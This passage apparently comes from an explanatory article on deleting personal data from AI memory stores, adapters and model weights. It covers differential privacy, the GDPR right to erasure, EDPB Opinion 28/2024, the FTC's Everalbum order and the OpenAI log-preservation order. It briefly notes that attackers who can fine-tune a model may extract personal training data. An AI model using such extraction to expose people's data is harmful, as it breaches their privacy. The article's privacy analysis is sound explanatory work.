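| 8 messages | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 / 21.6 | 8 |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 / 24.1 | 10 |
| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 / 23.3 | 11 |

Writing notes from a few messages at a time made deletion far less destructive and gave better answers, at least with this small model. It also led the model to copy secrets more faithfully, so a system that deletes only the original record leaves more of them in the notes. When the larger model wrote notes from whole sessions, deleting 1% of messages cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8, and having the model rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages restored it to 27.9.

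Linera has limits that no storage system can avoid. It can't recall copies that left the system before the deletion request. If the customer mentioned diabetes in two messages, deleting one leaves the other. Deleting a message also doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

### An adapter for one customer, a lesson from many

The usual contrast, in which stores are easy to delete from and weights are not, fails in two cases.

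If the shop trains a separate small adapter on each customer's conversations, it can remove what the adapter learned from a departing customer by deleting the adapter's file and its backups. This is as complete as deleting a folder of notes, because the other adapters and the shared model contain nothing from that customer. Deleting the file is not enough if the shop merged adapters to save space or also fine-tuned the shared model on everyone's conversations.

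To remove one fact, such as the diabetes remark, the shop has to retrain the adapter without it. Retraining on a few hundred examples costs only a few dollars in computing, but the shop must have kept the other conversations.

A lesson distilled from many customers is stored as plain text but belongs to no single customer. Suppose the lesson about swollen feet came from 200 customers, and 1% of customers ask for erasure each year. Under Linera's rule, one request is enough to delete the lesson, so the chance of losing it within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, even though removing one customer hardly changes what the other 199 showed. The shop could rewrite the lesson from the remaining conversations each time, but it would then have to keep all of them, which is bad for privacy.

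A better approach is to limit how much any one person can affect the lesson. Differential privacy can do this with little loss of accuracy. Adding or removing one customer changes a count by at most one, so the shop can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the count is typically off by about two customers, which hardly matters when the true figure is around 200. The shop could then save "about 200 customers with swollen feet asked for a wider fit" and keep it when one of them asks for erasure. This works if someone decided beforehand what to count. If a model reads the conversations and writes the lesson freely, one customer's unusual story can still end up in it.

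The same noise does far more damage in fine-tuning, because it must be added to the gradient for every trainable weight at every step instead of to a single number.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. A company must delete personal data without undue delay in several situations, including when it no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. It has a month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex. Exceptions include data that the company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. The shop may have to keep the refund amount for its tax records, but it is unlikely to need the medical reason for the refund.

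The GDPR covers information about an identifiable person in any format, including notes, embeddings and backups. Whether it also covers model weights has been more disputed. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, and that people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the stricter view in its *Opinion 28/2024* that December that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's training data from it and the chance of obtaining that data through questions are both insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The evidence regulators can consider includes membership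 inference and extraction tests. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model.

Li and colleagues' findings matter under this test. If a customer or attacker can fine-tune the model, checking it only by asking it questions underestimates the means they might use. A company that offers its weights for download therefore has more to prove than one that offers only a chat window.

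European law has since moved towards judging whether data is personal from the position of whoever holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot reverse the codes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data. For sensitive data that remains in an AI model, the proposal would let a company block the data from appearing in outputs if removing it took disproportionate effort. Suppression, which is what most unlearning achieves, would then be legally sufficient in some cases.

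A California law in force since January 2025 states that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in individual cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete both users' photos and the face-recognition models it had built from them.

A court can also order a company to keep data that users have asked it to delete, even if those users aren't part of the lawsuit. In May 2025, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but the company still had to hold what it had already saved. A later order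 required it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

### Where the store sits

The preservation order didn't cover business customers whose contracts with OpenAI provided for zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored data from them to preserve. Where the data is stored determines who can read it, who has to act on an erasure request and whose legal disputes can affect it.

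A store on the user's own device gives the user the most control. A phone app could keep the note about diabetes locally, and the user could delete it without asking anyone. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the app sends the note there each time the model uses it. *DP-MemView* describes systems that replace private details with placeholders before sending text to the cloud, then restore the real values on the device. This works well for a name, address or order number, which the model rarely needs to know, but less well for a health condition, because the model can't recommend suitable shoes without knowing what is wrong with the customer's feet.

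The shop can also keep the memory data on its own systems, as it does with Anthropic's memory tool. With a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic does not keep the text after returning the response. The shop can delete records, keys and backups on its own schedule, but it is responsible for doing so. Anthropic says Claude will usually refuse to write sensitive information into memory files but suggests adding stricter checks, which seems wise for a shop that sells to people with medical conditions.

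Storing the data with the provider takes the least work, since the provider handles search, access controls and backups. But the shop then depends on the provider's deletion process and can't inspect the copies. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT has separate operations for deleting saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps. They also found little in providers' public documentation about what happens to memories derived from deleted ones.

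Fine-tuning through a provider's service raises the same issue, because the provider stores both the training file and the resulting weights. With an open model, a shop can keep both on its own servers. Even then, if a customer sues over a refused refund, the shop may have to preserve that customer's conversations, including the remark about diabetes, until the case ends.
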